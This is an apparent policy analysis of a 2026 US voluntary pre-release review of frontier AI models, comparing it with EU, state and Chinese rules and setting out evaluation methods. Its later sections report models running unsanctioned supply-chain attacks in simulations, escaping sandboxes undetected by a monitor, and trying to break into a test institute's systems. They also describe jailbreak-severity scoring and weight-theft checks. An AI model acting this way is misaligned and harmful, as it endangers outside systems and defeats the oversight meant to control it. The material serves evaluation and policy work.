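President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to build a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The NSA director uses the benchmark to decide which models are covered frontier models. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government early access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would also receive it early.

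The law firm Ropes & Gray thought it significant that an intelligence agency, not a civilian standards body, decides which commercial models are covered. A foreign developer may not want to hand its model to American signals intelligence. The public also cannot comment on the criteria, because they are classified. Rules for sensitive technology are normally less secret than this. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

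Sources disagree on what the order's 30-day period precedes. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) describes a review of up to 30 days before public release, as much of the press did. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a Chinese report on the framework, Gao (2026) says the government and the trusted partners share a period of up to 30 days before the public launch. But the text in the Federal Register lets developers give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release "to other trusted partners". The public launch comes after that, and the order sets no date for it.

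Suppose a developer gives the government access on March 1 and uses the full 30 days. The press reads the order to mean that the public could have the model on March 31. But the order's wording allows only the trusted partners to have it that day, and they may have it to themselves for a week or for three months. A business that plans its own product around "30 days" could therefore be months too early.

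The 30 days are also a limit on access. The order does not require officials to pass or fail a model at the end of that period, or to reply at all. Section 5 states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer still waiting on day 45 could not sue under it.

Under the final clause of Section 3, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because it leaves other sources of authority intact, and Section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies already have. The Commerce Department therefore did not breach the clause when it used export-control law against Anthropic ten days later. The president gave up little by including the clause, since, as Just Security argued, he could not lawfully have created a mandatory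 permit without a statute.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 first showed how the voluntary approach worked when a company and the government wanted different things. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked OpenAI to give the model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model on June 24 with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

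OpenAI complied on June 26, offering the flagship version, Sol, and two smaller ones to roughly 20 customers. It has described the government's part in choosing them differently to different audiences. Its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), refers to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds like simple notification. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) includes OpenAI's account of sending names and receiving feedback. But Altman had told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information quoted in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). What he told staff is probably the most accurate description, because he had less reason to be diplomatic with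 his own employees.

Under OpenAI's own safety policy, the model had not reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome browser, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one. OpenAI still gave its own reason for a phased release, which was that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. This is not evidence of a free choice, because Altman also posted that the limited preview was "bad news" and that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. In the announcement, OpenAI complained that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders, and said it should not become the long-term default.

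CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given the company a green light. The public launch followed on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

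This is correct as a statement of law but hard to accept as an account of those two weeks. OpenAI wanted a broad launch, officials wanted a narrow one, and the broad launch came after officials had finished testing. On the day OpenAI agreed, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks under a government order. OpenAI had been discussing the release with the administration since before that order, and nobody has reported a threat against the company, but it did not need one to see the risk of refusing. The closest example of what refusal might bring is Anthropic's. On June 12, Amodei declined to withdraw a model and the export-control letter arrived that afternoon, though that dispute concerned an alleged weakness in a model already on sale.

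### Who chooses the first users

In July the government's role seemed to be growing. In an article republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which companies could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the members of their own early-access programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. One of CNBC's two anonymous sources expected future rollouts to require explicit government approval of each partner. An official again replied that the government does not approve releases and that all such contacts are voluntary.

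The reported practice goes beyond the order's text, which has developers "collaborate" with the government on choosing partners. CNBC linked the change to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the administration launched that week. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. A person familiar with the plans told CNBC that Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of access to new models.

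A place on the list is valuable because a bank that gets a Mythos-class model in March can repair its systems before attackers have anything similar, while its competitor waits. De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at about 100 in early August and noted that officials had published no criteria for joining. She thinks this may prove the most consequential part of the process, because small firms and researchers have no standing to negotiate for a place.

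### The framework that few people have read

The White House announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) observed that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official answered that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sent edits to a draft in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). On August 4 officials went through the document with those three companies and about ten others.

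People briefed at the White House described some of the framework's contents to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risks". The classified benchmark may supply these definitions, but that helps only the companies that officials choose to tell. Officials asked for models as close to release as possible, not early versions.

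The national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary lead the review together, and the White House has put nobody in overall charge, according to Gao. A developer that satisfies one of them can't be sure the others will agree. Anthropic already had to deal with several senior officials at once in June.

One reported term could make the review burdensome for developers. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company would have to stop or limit internal use of its best model for up to a month, and the government would gain some control over internal use, which most earlier proposals ignored. The phrase could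 also refer to government employees, because the order requires protection against insider risk while the government has access. Only the text of the terms could show which reading is right, and a developer needs to know before deciding whether to volunteer.

The framework leaves out open-weight models and, by Axios' account, states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The exclusion is awkward for security, because nobody can recall these models once they are released. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, whose makers have no reason to take part. This explains why the framework would not cover Chinese models, but American developers of open-weight models might well have volunteered. Officials told companies on August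 4 that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

Among smaller companies, some open-weight developers told Nolan they feared that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models, and did not know whether they could submit their own. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies that officials did not brief may stay out of the scheme because they know too little about its terms. Secrecy therefore also makes the scheme less effective as a security measure. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline it.

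Twenty-eight organisations asked the president on September 9 to publish the framework, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress could not sensibly write a law without knowing what the executive was already doing.

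The day after the letter, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still private. It remained private on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders still did not know, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That question matters to the UK AI Security Institute, which tests American models before launch.

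### The launches and pledges of September

Neither of the big September launches clarified the government's role. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and limited its stronger counterpart, Mythos 5.1, to selected organisations. OpenAI announced the same day that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk. It released the model two days later without the most advanced cyber abilities. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *GPT-6 Astra Crosses a New Capability Threshold* (2026) describes a rollout that began with a limited set of organisations and then reached paying users, with the advanced abilities reserved for trusted Daybreak users.

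By OpenAI's own scale, Astra was more dangerous than GPT-5.6, whose release officials had delayed. The accounts of both launches describe the limits as the companies' decisions and leave unclear what part, if any, a government review played. Developers may have learned to stage their releases without being asked, which would be good for security and need no licence. Or officials may have set the same limits in private, and customers would be unable to tell the difference.

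At the end of September the administration added a second voluntary arrangement. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with the president. The companies promised independent audits, controls to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. The pledge adds checks inside the companies, but customers cannot use it to predict when the government might restrict a model.

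### The case that this is a licence

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made the fullest version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to a licence, but argues that together the steps let the administration set the standard a model must meet, decide who may use it early and influence when everyone else can. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat behind each new request. His main worry is that officials could abuse secret rules. He writes that they could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while a rival with ties to the president's family launches.

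These cases are hypothetical, and Conner offers no evidence that anything like them has happened. He also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict models. He objects to a power that involves no disclosure and no role for the courts or Congress.

Critics with quite different politics described the policy in the same way. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Adam Thierer of R Street expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's policy. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that a company cannot really refuse once the White House has decided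 that its model is a security risk. Such wide agreement makes it unlikely that the charge is only partisan. But these critics were mostly reacting to the same two events, the Anthropic order and the GPT-5.6 request, and none of them could examine the framework.

A voluntary review can also become hard to decline without any threat from officials. Ropes & Gray's lawyers noted that schemes with broad participation tend to become the accepted standard of care. Once every large developer submits its models, a hospital may refuse to buy an unreviewed one, and after an accident a court may ask why the developer turned down a free safety test. De Mooy points out that the government could encourage participation by letting companies say that their models completed the review. If customers came to look for that statement, the review would be nearly compulsory for any developer that sells to cautious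 buyers.

In reply, the administration cites the order's text and the absence of any known penalty for skipping a review. The second point deserves more weight than the critics give it. Anthropic had let government testers attack Fable 5 before the launch, so the June order did not punish a company for skipping a review. The company's refusal to withdraw the model on request seems to have prompted the order.

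For a business, though, that makes matters worse. A real licence is a burden beforehand, but it gives its holder something to rely on, usually the right to sell until the agency revokes the permission for stated reasons. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI waited 13 days and, by the White House's own account, received no permission, so it bore the delay of a licence without the protection. Anthropic believed that it had the government's approval and lost its model three days after launch. The approach was fast because officials needed only a conversation to narrow a launch that was days away, but it was unpredictable because the outcome did not bind them afterwards.

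### Schemes with a basis in law

Other governments have written their powers into published law, with very different effects on a launch.

| Scheme | Must the developer get approval before launch? | What officials can do afterwards | What a company can read beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | Not by law | Nothing under the order itself; other powers remain | The order, but not the threshold or the framework |
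| European Union | No | Require changes, restriction or withdrawal; impose fines | The law, a computation threshold and the procedure |
| California, New York, Illinois | No | Mainly impose fines | Thresholds, duties and reporting deadlines |
| China | Yes, for many services open to the public | Order corrections or suspend the service | The rules, the test standard and a list of accepted services |

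The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, but it does not need approval to launch.

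The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Article 93 of the Act lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", which is nearly as vague as the standard behind the American export-control letter. The procedure differs, however, because Article 94 gives the provider the protections of an older EU regulation on product safety. Officials must state their exact grounds, explain how to appeal, and normally allow at least ten working days for a response. In urgent cases they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review what they did.

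On paper, the Commission could move within days and a company would still know the steps, but its first big case suggests a slower pace. OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents later that month. According to The Next Web, the Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they test and contain their models. On December 4, more than four months after OpenAI's admission, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The comparison with June is not quite fair, because both companies had stopped the incidents and no one needed an order that evening. Some lawyers also think that the Act's exemption for research covers tests on unreleased models, in which case the Commission would have no authority over what happened.

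Three American states rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model by a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require yearly independent audits of large developers, the first such duty in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

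These laws are easy to plan for because a developer knows its revenue and its deadlines, and a downstream business doesn't have to worry that a late report will take its product offline. For the same reason, the laws do little in an emergency. At most, they help the government act faster by giving it information, and that information is limited. California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly in terms of deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developer. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards without hurting anyone, so the law would probably not have required Anthropic to report it.

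China has gone furthest towards approval before launch, though it calls the procedure a filing. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they open the service to everyone, so "filing" understates the requirement, much as "voluntary" did for GPT-5.6. The regulator publishes the names of accepted services and had counted 302 by the end of 2024.

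In some respects this is more predictable than the American review. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk and sets pass marks. For example, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A business that builds on an accepted model through a programming interface can use a simpler local registration. But the measures set no deadline for the security assessment, and categories such as content that violates "core socialist values" leave officials wide discretion. Officials can also suspend a service that refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one, without waiting for a new law.

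The Chinese standard mainly tests a chatbot's output for political content, discrimination and infringement of rights. A model could pass it and still be excellent at breaking into computers. The measures regulate services and don't specifically address the publication of a model's weights, although attackers and defenders abroad get Chinese models such as GLM-5.3 through published weights.

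## What a review before release can check

A review can find only the dangers it tests for. China's standard for chatbots could miss a model's ability to hack, and outsiders can't tell what the American review would catch because the White House kept its framework private. But testers and developers have described enough of their methods to show what a thorough review could cover, and the table lists six checks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) already do much of what the first three rows describe.

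| Check | Question | Access that testers need |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | What can an attacker do with the model that existing tools do not allow? | The model with its safeguards reduced or removed |
| Safeguards | How hard is it to get past them? | The finished product, with its safeguards on |
| Behaviour of agents | Does the model do harmful things that nobody asked for? | The model in a simulated environment, ideally with its written reasoning |
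| Protection of the weights | Could someone steal the model's parameters? | The developer's systems, staff and security records |
| Readiness after release | Can the developer notice misuse and narrow access quickly? | The developer's procedures, and a live drill |
| Time to patch | Have defenders fixed the flaws that the model can find? | A confidential list of flaws and fixes |

### Dangerous capabilities, compared with existing tools

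*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes three ways to measure a dangerous ability. The method that takes the fewest resources compares a new model with an older one that was safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, testers can stop there. Otherwise, they can ask experts what prevents most people from making a biological weapon and test whether the model removes that obstacle. If novices lack laboratory skills, testers check whether the model can guide them through laboratory procedures. The method that takes the most resources simulates a large part of an attack. Novices work through a harmless version of the steps, some with the model and some without it, and testers compare how many in each group succeed.

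The result depends heavily on which tools the group without the new model may use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 of 60 novices succeed with the new model and 6 of 60 succeed with only a search engine. The model seems to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. But if the second group can also use last year's open-weight model, 13 of them succeed. The new model then adds only about 3 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. Testers should therefore worry more about a large gain over the best tools attackers already have than about a high score by itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of this baseline as an open question. Without an agreed baseline, a developer and a government can run the same test and disagree about what it found.

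UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. MLex's summary of the findings, *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), reported that in some aspects of chemistry and biology the models far surpassed experts with doctorates. This is good evidence of the models' knowledge but weaker evidence that a novice could use them to make a weapon, because the novice would still need materials, equipment and practice.

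Testers can measure hacking more directly by letting a model attack software on an isolated network. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages, and the model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

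The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for the older open-weight model GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

The average makes the model look safer than it is, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%. On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately left a route through it. The institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, once someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

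UK AISI has since built a harder network without a planted route, called Zero Energy, and had specialists review its security design. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models, and both Astra models solved the network. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what an attacker could gain by getting past them. An ordinary customer would not see the same performance.

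No agreed score separates an acceptable model from a dangerous one. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that thresholds are hard to set and test. Good tests are also expensive. Axios reported in July that routine cyber benchmarks had become too easy for many frontier models. Harder tests need serious flaws that nobody has published. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

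### Why outsiders should run the tests

A developer can choose tests on which its model does well. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's own results put the model about two months behind American models. CAISI found it about eight months behind, using benchmarks it had committed to in advance, including some that DeepSeek could not have trained on. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one benchmark to rule out a mistake in its own setup.

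CAISI combines results from different benchmarks with a method that examiners use to compare students. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*. The chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)), so it is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then converts ability into points, with each additional 200 points tripling the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 received 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving. This ranking is useful, but a model with an average overall score can still have one dangerous skill.

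DeepSeek wanted to look strong, but a developer facing a safety review may want its model to score low on hacking, because a low score avoids delays. That is another reason for outsiders to choose the tests.

CAISI has agreements that let it test American models before release. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, experts from across government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, did not publish the results with this count, so the count shows that CAISI has experience but not how often a review changed a launch. CAISI has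 described some reviews of Chinese models in detail, including its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which followed that model's release.

### How much of the model testers can see

External testers can often use a model only as a customer would. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access to make such arrangements easier to compare.

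| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 (grey-box) | They also see some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | A large jump in ability |
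| AL3 (white-box) | They see all the internal data and can train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a launch that depends on the result |

Even at the lowest level, a developer can give testers a version that does not refuse requests. But testers can easily miss a rare harmful answer. If a model gives one once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, while a product that receives the same request a million times will give that answer about 100 times. With the probabilities from AL2, a tester can calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear. This is especially useful because, as Axios reported, several testing groups may have to share one connection with a cap on its use.

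At AL3, testers can also train the model on a dangerous task to see whether it has a skill it does not normally show. This level seems most justified for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can train it the same way.

Deeper access also creates risks. A dishonest tester could use an unrestricted model for a real attack, and a careless one could leak how the safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. They argue that better access reduces both false alarms and missed dangers, because testers have the information to interpret an odd result. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues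 believe their access levels match the code's standards, but this is their interpretation, not the European Commission's.

### Safeguards under attack

To test safeguards, experts try to make the finished product do what it should refuse to do. They record how long this takes, how much skill it requires, and how much prohibited behavior a successful method unlocks. Testers should worry most if somebody quickly finds a universal jailbreak.

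In UK AISI's tests, the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found some way around the safeguards of every system, but reviewers can use the effort required to tell a weakly protected product from a strongly protected one. However, a team that finds no jailbreak in 100 hours has shown only that one is hard to find, and thousands of users may together spend far longer looking.

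Testers also need to know what the safeguards are meant to block. In July, Anthropic published a list for Fable 5 with four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as writing exploits or testing a client's defences by breaking in. Security professionals do this every day, but Fable 5 blocks it until Anthropic has a better way to recognise them.
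- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other models can also find. Fable 5 allows some of these requests and blocks many others as a precaution.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging and installing fixes, which the classifiers block only by mistake.

Getting Fable 5 to point out a simple flaw falls in the third category, while getting it to produce working ransomware is a serious failure. Without such a list, a tester could describe either result as having "bypassed the safeguards".

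### Rating a jailbreak

Security specialists have a common scale for the severity of software flaws, but the AI industry has none for jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level should be several times more serious than the one below it. Reviewers score four criteria:

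- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little work and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

Reviewers add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and the finding is CJS-0.

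Suppose a specialist spends three months finding a long series of prompts that makes a model write an exploit for one previously unknown flaw in widely used banking software. No other tool can write this exploit, and the specialist reports the finding privately.

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, the maximum | The exploit is as good as an expert's and could do severe harm |
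| Breadth | 0 | The technique works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | 0 | It took months of specialist work and remains confidential |

Nearly all the points come from one criterion, and the total is far below that of Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 jailbreak. That example, described in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), is a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards for many kinds of attack. However, the draft lets reviewers raise the level when a narrow technique reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software, so in this case their judgement would matter more than the total.

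The score can also change while the model stays the same. If someone posts the prompts online, discoverability rises to its maximum. If a free open-weight model can write the same exploit six months later, the capability gain falls to zero and the jailbreak would be reassessed as CJS-0. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it before then would have been severe, but today any scanner can find it.

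The companies drafting this scale would use it to judge their own products. Its rule about capability gain also matches Anthropic's defence in June that weaker models could reproduce the disputed Amazon finding. The rule is still sensible, but whoever chooses the tools for comparison can strongly influence the score. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers, reports that developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is and set the timetable for fixes on their own. A government could use the four criteria and leave the scoring to CAISI or another body that doesn't sell models.

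### How agents behave

A model that works alone for hours can do damage without any attacker. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI gave it ordinary cybersecurity tests in a simulated world and checked whether it would attack targets outside the task. Other AI models generated the entire environment, so Astra could not reach any real system (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with a component that other people's software relies on. Astra did this in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). It invented identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, carried out such attacks less often.

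The percentage does not predict how often Astra would do this for customers, because UK AISI had turned off the classifiers meant to block such actions and a hacking test may encourage a model to attack. The comparison with the earlier models is more informative because it suggests the newer model was worse in this respect. The behaviour is also probably not just a product of simulation, since agents had already broken into real systems during tests that summer.

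UK AISI has separately tested whether models can escape when told to, which measures ability rather than the inclination measured by the supply-chain test. The researchers placed each model in a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can reach, and had a monitor watch its actions but not its reasoning. They tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The Chinese news site Ifeng summarised the results in December.

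Models may also cheat on the tests. UK AISI once set up a hacking test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's test systems. This triggered a security alert but did no damage. UK AISI uses a monitor to count cheating attempts and treats the total as a minimum, because the monitor misses some.

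Such tests can hurt outsiders if the test environment is not secure. UK AISI disclosed in August that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. On October 1, UK AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. If a law made one institute's test a condition of release, a pause like this would delay every launch.

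### Protecting the weights from theft

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been stolen or openly released. A reviewer therefore needs to know what kind of thief the developer could stop. Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), ranging from a company that can stop amateurs to one that could withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

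To check how easily a model's weights could be stolen, inspectors find out who can read them and where copies are. They also hire specialists to try to break in and take a dummy file the same size as the weights. If the weights are 2 terabytes and the network lets out no more than 50 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 40 days to copy them over the network, which gives the security team time to notice. Inspectors should worry if one employee can copy the weights alone, or if nobody notices when the dummy file leaves.

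Many developers have already promised some protection for their model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies, including what they say about weight security. These policies show what a company intends, so reviewers still have to check whether the company does it. Even a successful inspection can't rule out a bribed employee or a flaw that only a foreign intelligence service knows about. The review may also add to the danger if testers receive their own copy of the weights, a risk they can avoid by using the model through the developer's servers.

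### Readiness after release

Some jailbreaks will get past any review, so the developer has to be able to deal with them later. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic said that besides blocking requests as they arrive, it looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, gathers information about attackers, pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks and responds rapidly when one turns up. In June 2026 the company added a programme for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. It promised to start adding preliminary protections immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

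A reviewer can test such promises with a drill. For example, testers could report a made-up jailbreak at two o'clock on a Sunday morning and measure how long someone with authority takes to reply. They could then ask the developer to block one type of request, one customer or one country without affecting anyone else, including customers who reach the model through a cloud company. A developer fails the drill if nobody answers, or if it can only switch off the whole model. Anthropic would probably have failed the part about countries on June 12, when it could not sort users by nationality.

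Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Developers also share some warnings with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A government that learns of a jailbreak this way could ask other developers whether the same technique works on their models.

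A drill shows that a company can respond quickly, but not that it will when the response costs money. Companies may also perform better in a drill they expect than in a real emergency, so an unannounced drill gives better evidence.

### Whether defenders have had time to patch

A model that finds thousands of software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have repaired them. To measure progress, reviewers need a confidential list of the serious flaws the model found, showing when the software's maker learned of each one, whether a fix exists and how many users have installed the fix. Anthropic has promised to take part in the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which could collect much of this information.

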